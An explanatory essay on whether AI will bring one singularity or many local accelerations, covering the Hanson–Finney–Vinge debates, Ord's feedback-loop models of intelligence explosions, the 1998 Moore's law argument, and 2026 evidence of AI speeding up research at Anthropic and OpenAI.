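Hanson objected to the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. He argued that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up greatly in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still have been too weak to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and the world's ability to solve problems might then multiply with it. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but still estimated that the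 economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

Finney also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure. People are conservative and have a lot of existing equipment, so laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He imagined a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could while others hung back. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way: "There have always been lots more ideas than we can implement."

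If Hanson is right, a laboratory that produces ten times as many ideas mostly lengthens the queue of ideas. Firms could pick better ideas from a longer queue, but, as with drug candidates, having a hundred times as many to choose from brings far less than a hundred times the benefit. The history of the electric motor supports his view. Manufacturers were already looking beyond the single long shaft in the 1890s, but the gains came a generation later. Finney's shear is also visible, though so far it is mild. In October 2026, about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine.

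Neither man's argument shows that industries take up a technology at a fixed rate. American factories adopted electric power much faster in the 1920s than before, once power was cheap, labour was expensive and investors were willing to pay for new plants.

### Whether AI agents will spread faster

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position close to Hanson's but expect much more of the technology. They chart views of AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues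 score high on both. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change.

They do not treat the obstacles as permanent. When someone points out that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, they reply that the analysis should start there, and that the next question is how to make testing faster. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet.

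The best argument against them begins with the causes of delay in Damron's mills. Most of these are weak or absent for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent runs on computers and networks that firms already have, and a firm can rent one by the month, so it needs no large loan and doesn't have to scrap a working plant. When the developer improves the agent, every customer can get the new version at once, whereas a factory owner had to buy new motors. Workers also don't have to wait for their employers. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

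Unlike electric motors, agents might also do some of the reorganising. They can write the software that links two departments, move old records into a new system and teach employees how to use it. Much of the uncounted investment in the J-curve is work of this kind. If agents made it cheap, the dip would be shorter and the gains would come sooner. Where an established firm still refused to change, a new one could use agents from the start, much as a new mill could use electricity without abandoning an old engine. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms.

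This is a good argument for rapid first use, and the Census figures support it. It is less convincing for intensive use, because some of what slows firms down can't be delegated. Managers have to agree on who loses authority and who answers for mistakes. At small businesses, 47% of workers named privacy or security as a barrier, and 41% were unsure how AI applied to their business. An agent could more easily help them see how AI applies than resolve their privacy or security concerns.

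Firms that rent AI models from a few suppliers also risk losing access suddenly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A firm that had reorganised around those models would have had to stop work or use weaker ones, so a cautious manager has reason to keep the old way of working available.

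## The view that there will be many small singularities

Industries take up computing at different speeds, so they may also speed up at different times. On one view, technology will keep changing this way, with many small singularities and no great one. The phrase covers a family of claims rather than a single school of thought. Some people expect separate bursts in separate fields. Others expect them in particular firms, countries or social groups, or one after another over a long period.

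Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes two uses of the word "singularity". In the first, an exponentially improving technology disrupts a single business or area of life, after years of falling short of its enthusiasts' hopes. In the second, every aspect of life is disrupted at the same time. Hardly anyone denies that single industries get disrupted, but people disagree about whether these disruptions will stay separate or turn out to be the early stages of one that affects everything.

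### Bursts in different fields

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. One of them, Alexander Chislenko, expected periods of ever faster growth in many areas but no single point at which everything would speed up without limit. He based this partly on the history of forecasting. People first plotted world population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Each time, they chose a quantity that was about to peak, because its growth is most exciting then, and all of earlier history looked like a preparation for it. Later they forgot that quantity and moved on to another.

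Chislenko also thought that extra resources help with some problems much more than others. Some problems are solved once they get enough resources, some bring increasing returns, and progress on others had already stalled. His example of a stalled problem, the accuracy of weather forecasts, was a poor one, since forecasts have kept improving. He argued more convincingly that if today's machines can model the mind of a small insect, machines with a million times the memory and speed will model many such minds very fast, but anything cleverer will need new methods of design.

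Vinge agreed that people focus on whatever is about to peak, but replied that computing hardware still deserves special attention because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. If superhuman intelligence never came, he wrote, people would find other things to be enthusiastic about, and progress would continue along limited paths. Vinge therefore accepted something close to Chislenko's picture, but only for a world without superhuman intelligence.

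Max More, another of the 13, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a machine far cleverer than any person would need money and partners, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. One or a few such machines would hardly speed up the economy. More's surge is a single broad acceleration spread over years or decades, without a sudden break or separate bursts.

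In the mailing-list debate between Finney and colleagues, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted "several sharp spikes", from nanotechnology, quantum computing and AI that improves its own programs. He saw these as parts of one runaway process, although his wording sounds closer to the idea of many small singularities. Once a machine had transhuman scientific ability, he expected the singularity to follow in anywhere from an hour to a year. Spikes in several technologies can belong to one event if they come close together and reinforce one another.

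An essay written after internet stocks collapsed in the early 2000s used "singularity" to mean the moment of greatest change, which it placed in the middle of an S-curve. Growth stops accelerating at that point, and the slowdown ruins everyone who invested on the assumption that the acceleration would continue. The essay predicted several such moments over the next hundred years. Zones of upheaval would appear like bubbles in a boiling liquid, each confined to its own place and soon over.

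*The Anti-Singularity*, published on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests that bursts might stay in their own fields because general intelligence may not exist. A clever mind can exploit patterns that make a subject simpler, but some subjects may have no such patterns. One example is Rule 30, a simple mathematical rule for colouring each row of a grid from the row above. The result is so irregular that the only practical way to work out a distant row is to compute all the rows before it. Living things are also hard to understand, because evolution assembled them over billions of years from whatever happened to work. Progress in biology therefore comes piece by piece and "rarely generalizes".

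AI would still be very powerful in such a world, since it can try millions of possibilities in the time a person takes to try one. But there would be many different AIs, each adapted to its own surroundings, and people would look after them like gardeners. The essay starts from a proposal by Jiayi Weng to have language models write and endlessly revise sets of rules for particular tasks. One such set, written by GPT-5.4, plays the video game Doom, and a breakthrough there would not help with drug design.

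### Bursts in particular countries and firms

In *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?* (2012), on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle imagines quite different technologies each producing a singularity at about the same time. He had not seen the idea elsewhere, and he calls it a flight of fancy because he is sceptical about singularities in general.

Searle's bursts differ between countries because their histories, needs and laws differ. China had fewer qualms than Western countries about studying the genetics of intelligence, which Germany and the United States had good reason to avoid because of their history of eugenics. Japan had a shrinking population and little immigration, so it needed robots to do the work. The United States wanted robots too, but mainly to keep its soldiers out of danger. Strict rules on testing medicines might push research on drugs that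 sharpen thinking into countries with looser rules.

A small lead in one technology could then grow. Suppose a society makes a breakthrough in AI while its laws still forbid genetic enhancement. AI helps to improve AI, and by the time the laws change, genetic enhancement can no longer compete there. The opposite might happen in another society. Searle also suggests that superintelligent humans might end the process, because they would have little reason to build machines that made them obsolete.

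This view holds only if the differences between countries last. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it in minutes, so a country could keep its lead in AI only through secrecy, export controls or a larger supply of chips. Skills that people learn on the job, such as surgically implanting electronics in the brain, spread more slowly.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a version about companies. He defines a fully general tech company as a technology company that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. A tech company singularity happens when a technology company becomes fully general in this sense. In July 2021 Critch predicted that the first would happen between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 he changed the range to between 2027 and 2033. The first tech company singularity could happen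 before any AI can do everything a person can. A company still counts if it leaves its ability unused, perhaps to avoid the attention of regulators, so outsiders might not notice the change.

Medicine would be a hard test of this definition. Trials on people take years, so no company could develop a leading range of drugs from nothing in one year, however good its software. A rich enough company can already acquire such a range by buying a drug company, so the definition would have to exclude purchases to describe anything new. Slow industries such as medicine might then keep every company from meeting the definition for a long time.

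Others have expected the gaps to open between groups of people. Michael Lorrey, in the debate between Finney and colleagues, predicted that each nation would contain many civilisations that could not understand one another. Anyone several generations of software behind would be obsolete in work and culture. Vinge thought geography would matter less, and that something like a third world might be scattered through rich countries, "city block by city block". He also expected new technology to be so much better and so easy to install that even owners with huge investments in old equipment would have to switch, which would tend to close the gaps. So far the gaps in AI use between industries, and between large and small firms, are modest.

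### One burst after another

Searle's essay for Utopia or Dystopia also reports the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen's 2009 suggestion that two singularities might come in quick succession. In the first, ordinary computers would produce artificial minds, which would then cause the second by designing quantum computers.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes the whole of economic history as a succession of this sort, with abrupt jumps between eras and much faster growth in each new one. Sandberg gives the doubling times that Hanson fitted to estimates of world output over two million years. The economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate stayed roughly constant within each era, and each change of era took less time than the old economy needed to double.

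On these figures, farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry by another factor of about 140. A third change of similar size would make the economy double every 9 to 16 days. Two changes are very little to extrapolate from, and the figures for early humans can only be rough. But if Hanson is right about the past, singularities have already happened twice without anything becoming infinite.

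In his essays for the Foresight Institute, Hall connects each economic jump with an earlier burst of progress in handling information. Tally marks and cave pictures preceded farming, the printing press and science preceded industry, and computers and the internet are preceding the next jump. From the 1700s the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years, which he thinks foreshadowed the later growth of industry. However, he objects to an endless series of equal jumps because it would still lead to a mathematical singularity. If each era lasted the same number of doublings and each doubling took a hundredth as long as in the era before, all future eras would fit into a period about 1% as long as the present one. The bursts can continue indefinitely only if the jumps get smaller or the eras contain more doublings.

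Sandberg cites a smaller example within a single field, physics. D. J. LePoire estimated what fraction of the results in each branch, such as optics or quantum mechanics, had been found by a given date. The branches followed rough S-curves, and physics as a whole fitted a larger one centred on 1925. If a singularity is the midpoint of an S-curve, the one in physics happened about a century ago. The result depends heavily on a judgement of when a branch is complete.

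François Meyer and Jacques Vallee, whom Sandberg also cites, found that progress in areas such as power, speed and typesetting had been faster than exponential overall, and consisted of smaller S-curves for individual technologies. Finding many small bursts therefore does not rule out a large one, because growth in each technology can speed up and then stop while progress in the whole area keeps accelerating.

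### Local or global, fast or slow

Sandberg's distinction between local and global singularities helps sort these views. He adds that a singularity might be fast or slow, and distinguishes the timescales of computers, hardware development, human lives and history.

A burst can be "local" in two senses, confined either to one field or to one group of people. A new method of weather forecasting affects one field but soon reaches forecasters everywhere. Critch's company would be a single group that could enter any field.

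| Version | Confined to one field? | Confined to one group? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chislenko's fast-growing areas | Yes | No | Too fast for unaided people to follow |
| More's surge | No | No | Years, perhaps centuries |
| Yudkowsky's spikes | Each spike is, the whole is not | No | An hour to a year |
| Searle's national paths | Yes | Yes, a country or class | Not stated |
| Critch's tech company singularity | No | Yes, a company | About a year per industry |
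| *The Anti-Singularity* | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Hanson's eras | No | No | Less than one doubling time of the old economy |

Chislenko's version and *The Anti-Singularity* fit the phrase "many small singularities" best. Searle's version starts local in both senses, but one of his paths could come to dominate a whole society. Critch's version is the least stable, because a company able to lead any industry could soon stop being local if it used that ability.

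### One intelligence for every field

The main rival view is that a single general intelligence will drive progress in every field. Its supporters can also use the variety of technologies as an argument. John Clark wrote in the 1998 debate that AI, nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computing were all paths to the singularity, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere". The economist James Miller similarly argues that there are so many routes to an intelligence greater than ours that they are unlikely to all fail.

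If five routes each had a 20% chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of 67%. But the chances may not be independent. Vinge described a future in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, and every attempt at a really large system collapses. That obstacle would block several routes at once, and five routes with the same obstacle have little more chance than one. (Vinge did not put this forward as a true law. He offered it as the explanation people might give in 2050 if no singularity had come.)

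One route can also lead to another. In his 1998 comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology each to bring about the other fairly soon, in which case it would hardly matter which came first. A superintelligent machine could design the nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would supply enough computing power to make superintelligence much easier to achieve.

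Readers of *The Anti-Singularity* raised the best objection to its view that there will be many separate AIs. Even if biology can only advance by trial and error, one general machine could do the trials, or build the specialised AIs that do them. Humans are one species and work on both biology and mathematics. The Doom example supports the objection, because GPT-5.4, a general model, wrote the specialised rules. Claude Fable 5, another general model, likewise designed and built a correction to hurricane forecasts.

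Replying to a related suggestion that one high-level AI might manage all the specialised ones, the essay's author argued that such a manager would have the faults of any large bureaucracy. It would be confused, full of conflicting goals, and much less efficient than a swarm of simple AIs that act on local information and trade with one another. This claim about organisation could be true even if general intelligence exists. It is easier to defend than the claim that no intelligence is general, since a general model already works usefully in fields as different as weather and video games.

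However, a general intelligence might not speed up every field equally. It would still face the slow steps that hold up today's researchers, such as waiting for patients to recover in a drug trial. It could therefore produce fast bursts in mathematics and software but slow improvement in medicine. Someone who looked only at the results would see separate local accelerations, even though a single machine caused them all.

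### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, rejects the idea that any date on an exponential curve is special. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, he points out that an exponential on an ordinary chart always seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge. If computing power doubles every two years, about 97% of its total growth lies in the last ten years of the chart, whether the chart ends in 1986 or 2046. On a chart that runs a decade longer, the part that looked vertical becomes nearly flat.

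One of Kurzweil's charts plots how long ago major events happened against the time until the next one, and stops about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it indicated a singularity now. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then. Sandberg says such lists mislead because people have more information about recent events and find them more dramatic, so the events crowd together near the time when someone makes the list.

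Lorrey had reached a similar conclusion eight years earlier by another route. He argued that people who approach the singularity become more intelligent, so they can see further ahead and still think of themselves as ordinary humans. In his view, the singularity stays on the horizon and nobody reaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who had become more than human might see it that way. But in the debate between Finney and colleagues, he compared the change to the growth of an embryo into a child. He wrote that one can describe the child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is too large for that description to be very useful.

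Kelly's argument is sound for a smooth exponential, and it refutes any forecast that gets its date from the steep end of a chart. It doesn't apply to other shapes. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a particular date on any axes. An S-curve has a midpoint, and a trend whose growth rises from 2% a year to 20% bends even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. A local acceleration is such a bend. Kelly's point is therefore more of a problem for Kurzweil than for anyone who expects many small singularities, though it does imply that a field's recent growth counts as a burst only if it bends on a logarithmic scale.

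When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that what matters about a singularity is a phase transition, not the rate of growth. In a phase transition, the rules by which people or parts coordinate change suddenly while the underlying quantity rises smoothly. Water heated at a steady rate, for example, still boils at a definite temperature. Such transitions are real and local whatever axes are used to plot them. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused the two ideas, and wrote that a phase transition could come any day, long before "the singularity".

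Kelly still holds that nobody living through such a transition can see it. He calls language and writing singularities "of sorts", and thinks the people who acquired them noticed nothing unusual. That may be right for changes that took many generations, but it fits poorly with a field that keeps good records. Hurricane forecasters could see within one season that an AI model was more accurate than their older ones, because they score every forecast against what the storm did.

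### What would tell the views apart

Timing is the simplest thing to check. If bursts in different fields have a common cause, their dates should be closer together than chance would predict. Suppose twenty fields each have one burst per century, at a random date. The chance that some decade contains at least five of them is better than one in three, so a cluster of five is weak evidence of a common cause. The chance that some decade contains ten or more is below one in 10,000. A researcher would have to choose the fields beforehand, because anyone who looks for bursts after hearing about a few will find others from the same years.

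Scattered dates would be harder to interpret because they can still share a cause, as when factories reorganised around the electric motor at different times. One could therefore measure how long each field took to speed up after it first made heavy use of AI. If the delays are similar, a single technology is probably responsible, even when the calendar dates are far apart.

Measuring spillovers between fields would show whether bursts stay local. Suppose each burst sets off, on average, half a burst in another field. One burst then leads to two in total, including the original. If each sets off 0.9 of another, the total is ten. At an average of one or more, the chain no longer has to die out and could run through every field it can reach. A fairly small difference in how much fields help each other may therefore determine whether there are many small singularities or one large one. Hanson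 doubts that computers are useful enough elsewhere to pull the rest of the economy along, which amounts to a low estimate of this average.

Spillover between fields seems small so far, judging by drug research, where better protein prediction and faster early discovery have not yet shortened clinical trials. If the spillover were larger, a neighbouring field would progress faster than its own spending and earlier trend would predict.

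Even a clear common cause could operate at several levels. The AI models that forecast hurricanes and the ones that predict protein shapes are different networks, trained on different data, so progress in one doesn't automatically improve the other. They do share a general method, learning from large records, and they run on similar chips. If a single general model did both jobs, the connection would be much closer, because each new version could improve both at once. *The Anti-Singularity* leaves open what anyone could measure in advance to find out which kind of world we live in, and comparing these two cases would help answer that. One could improve a model on tasks from one field and then test it in fields for which nobody had prepared it. If the gains usually carried over, general intelligence would look real. If every field needed its own training and trial and error, the picture of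 many separate AIs would be more plausible.

An interruption in access to AI might show more directly whether the bursts of progress in different fields have a common cause. When Anthropic disabled its two most capable models for every customer in 2026, all the fields that depended on them lost access on the same day. If a longer interruption slowed progress in many fields at once, AI would be the common source of their bursts. If a field that made little use of AI sped up just as sharply as the others, AI could not be the whole explanation.

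## How a feedback loop can speed up one field, and what stops it

A field that uses better computers speeds up only as far as its slow steps allow. It could go further if each improvement also made the next one easier. Robin Hanson describes how this might happen in *Fund UberTool?*, a 2008 essay that opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Some of these relations form a cycle, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When a cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly. Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement. He writes that most storms soon run out, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

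Hanson then imagines a company, UberTool Corp, that plans to start such a storm. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those of today's web. The team was years ahead of everyone else and used its own tools every day. Yet the tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that good tools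 take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Eliezer Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work.

A feedback loop can also be complete and still achieve little. An optimizing compiler is a program that turns other programs into fast machine code, and it can do this to itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the compiler becomes perhaps 50% faster and then never improves again, because the faster version produces the same code as the old one, just sooner. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, ran out of useful revisions after making a few. Yudkowsky expected a loop of this kind either to stall like EURISKO or to grow explosively, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

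### The exponent r

The usual model of such a loop has one equation. Let A be the level of a technology, such as calculations per dollar. Then

dA/dt = k·A^r,

where k sets the pace and r measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the amount of improvement per year, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth eventually falls behind every exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

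The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for a technology whose first doubling takes a year.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | never |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | after 15 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | after 41 months |
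| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | after 24 months |

Small differences in r can change the long-run outcome but are hard to detect at first. Growth goes to infinity when r is 1.1 and keeps slowing down when r is 0.9. Yet the first three doublings take 34 months in the first case and 39 months in the second, a difference that ordinary year-to-year variation in a technology's progress could easily hide.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows where r might come from. He starts with a model by the economist Charles Jones:

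dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because people find the easy ideas first. With a constant number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's model, technology grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does.

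Now suppose that the researchers are AI programs, and that A is the efficiency with which they use computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the amount of research labour is L = C·A. This feedback adds λ to the exponent r, which becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord points out that this is really a model of an explosion in the amount of labour, since the programs need less computing power to run but become no more intelligent. An AI that could also make its successors more intelligent would have another way to speed up.

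### Why the length of each loop matters

The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, someone has to design a new chip, build it and install it before it can help with the chip after that. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time", and finds that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

A technology whose level, A, starts at 1 and grows by the square of its current value in each generation goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but every number in the series is finite. If each generation takes a year, only a finite number of generations have passed by any date, so A cannot be infinite. The continuous equation with r = 2 and k = 1 reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

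For A to reach infinity by some date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then, so the generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in this way if and only if that condition holds and improvement never levels off. Halving the generation time each round is fast enough, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, no matter how much each generation adds, because their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, A reaches infinity even if the improvements get smaller, adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3.

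In continuous equations, growth is faster than exponential but never infinite only in unusual cases, such as dA/dt = A·log A, which lies in the narrow gap between r = 1 and r slightly above 1. Ord argues that this becomes the normal form of very fast growth once each loop takes a minimum time. If a technology improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, its growth would keep getting faster without reaching infinity on any date, though someone watching it might expect otherwise.

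Suppose a technology's first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches 24 months. Now suppose no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because a test takes that long. The first four doublings still take 22.5 months. The fifth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one, so growth is exponential from month 22.5 onwards. The table counts only completed doublings.

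| Month | Every doubling takes 12 months | Times halve, minimum 6 months | Times halve, minimum 1 month | Times halve, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 22.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 32 | infinite |
| 36 | 8 | 32 | 131,072 | no value |

The last two columns are identical for the first 22.5 months, because the minimum has no effect until then. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, and that it would help to know how far the generation time can fall. The minimum also determines how much progress accelerates. With a minimum of six months, the technology is 32 times better after three years instead of eight times, a considerable acceleration but one that people could follow.

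### The Moore's law argument of 1998

The last column of the table follows the same pattern as an argument that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Yudkowsky later popularized. If computers double in speed every two years with humans doing the research, then computers as capable as humans will also need two years for the first doubling after they take over the research. They will then think twice as fast, so the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computing power will become infinite after four years.

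In the debate between Finney and colleagues, Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930, and the number of people working on computer hardware had also grown, without a matching fall in doubling times. He doubted that putting many people to work on computing in 1700 would have achieved much. He also did not expect the doubling time to halve if the industry doubled its research staff the next year.

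Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as "an introduction/illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback, not a technical argument". He agreed that nobody could justify extending the doublings forever. He argued that once machines can affect the speed of research, the human rate of progress is no longer a good guide. In 2008 he called his old wording horrifyingly naive but kept this view. He wrote that if improving computers were doing the research behind Moore's law, "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential".

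In Jones's model, the 1998 argument corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives r = 2. Hanson's examples are evidence that λ is well below 1 when a field adds people. They are weaker evidence about making the same researchers think faster, because one person thinking twice as fast avoids the duplicated work that may occur between two people. Faster thinkers would still have to wait for experiments and new factories, which the 1998 argument leaves out.

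According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up did not have to be exponential. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and with a first generation of two years, speed becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, speed never becomes infinite. The argument therefore does not depend on Moore's law continuing at its old pace, but it still requires generation times to shrink towards zero.

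### Computers that help to design computers

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, objected to the idea that unaided human minds had produced Moore's law. Engineers already used one chip to lay out and simulate the next, which then helped them design the one after that. He doubted that they could have built the chips of 1998 in two years, or perhaps at all, without earlier ones. He thought this feedback loop had been running for years and expected it to continue, but he could not see why growth should become explosive instead of staying exponential.

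The record since then supports him. The number of components on a chip doubled roughly twenty times in the four decades after 1975, or about once every two years. If r had been 1.1 throughout, the doubling time would have fallen from two years to six months. It didn't fall anywhere near that much, so r for the industry as a whole must have been very close to 1.

The loop was not running by itself, because chipmakers also increased their research effort by about 7% a year. Otherwise, an exponent so close to 1 would be a strange coincidence. Better design software offset part of the growing difficulty of the work, and more engineers offset the rest. Companies also planned their research around the two-year interval, so they had less reason to beat it by much.

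The same figures give a rough estimate of what would happen if chips did all the research. In Jones's model, a technology grows at a constant percentage rate if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Research effort grew by 7% a year and the number of components by about 35%, so β is about a fifth of λ. If the number of digital researchers rose in proportion to the power of the chips, r would be 1 + 0.8λ, which is above 1 for any positive λ.

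This is the best case for Yudkowsky's side, because it explains how the loop could have been exponential in the past and could become explosive if fully automated. In the past, the number of chip designers depended on budgets and on how many engineers universities trained, and a better chip did not produce another engineer. However, the calculation assumes that digital researchers can replace everything that grew along with the human staff, including test equipment and experimental chips. It also ignores how long each new generation of technology takes. A factory takes years to build, and Ord suggests that designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

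### AI research at Anthropic

Loops in AI research can be much shorter, because developers can change a model's training without building a factory. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, reports that each of the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in September that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

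These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast AI improves. Code is only one part of research, and people produce more of it when it takes less effort, including code that is less valuable. In July, when Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, Thomas Kwa of the research organisation METR argued in its *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive. Claude leads 26% of the work, and even if that share had taken no time, the whole job would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still led.

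That seems to have happened at Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly as a research assistant, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

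The size of the acceleration is uncertain: in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear right answers. Still, the acceleration was greater than many well-informed people had expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

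Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported a much bigger effect on their own work, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If a twelvefold increase in research labour made progress 1.9 times as fast, λ would be only about 0.26. The true value is probably higher, because that model was new and people had worked with weaker ones for most of the year. If productivity had averaged three times its old level, λ would be nearer 0.6. Either way, progress rose proportionally less than labour, as one would expect if researchers also need computing power for experiments.

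A doubled rate of progress suggests that r is above 1 but does not show how far above, because benchmark scores have no natural unit for measuring ability. If ability doubles d times while its percentage growth rate doubles once, then r = 1 + 1/d. A researcher who decides that the models became 16 times as capable in that period (four doublings) gets an r of 1.25, while one who decides that they became a million times as capable (about twenty doublings) gets 1.05.

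A new training method could also explain the speed-up without a feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, with roughly steady progress before and after, and Anthropic may have just adopted the new method on a large scale later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

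This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's finding, based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check, that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. A new method raises the rate of progress once, while a feedback loop with r above 1 should keep raising it. A second doubling of Anthropic's rate, without another major change of method, would therefore be much stronger evidence for the loop than the first doubling was.

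### OpenAI's falling loss

A second set of data comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI models since 2022 on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

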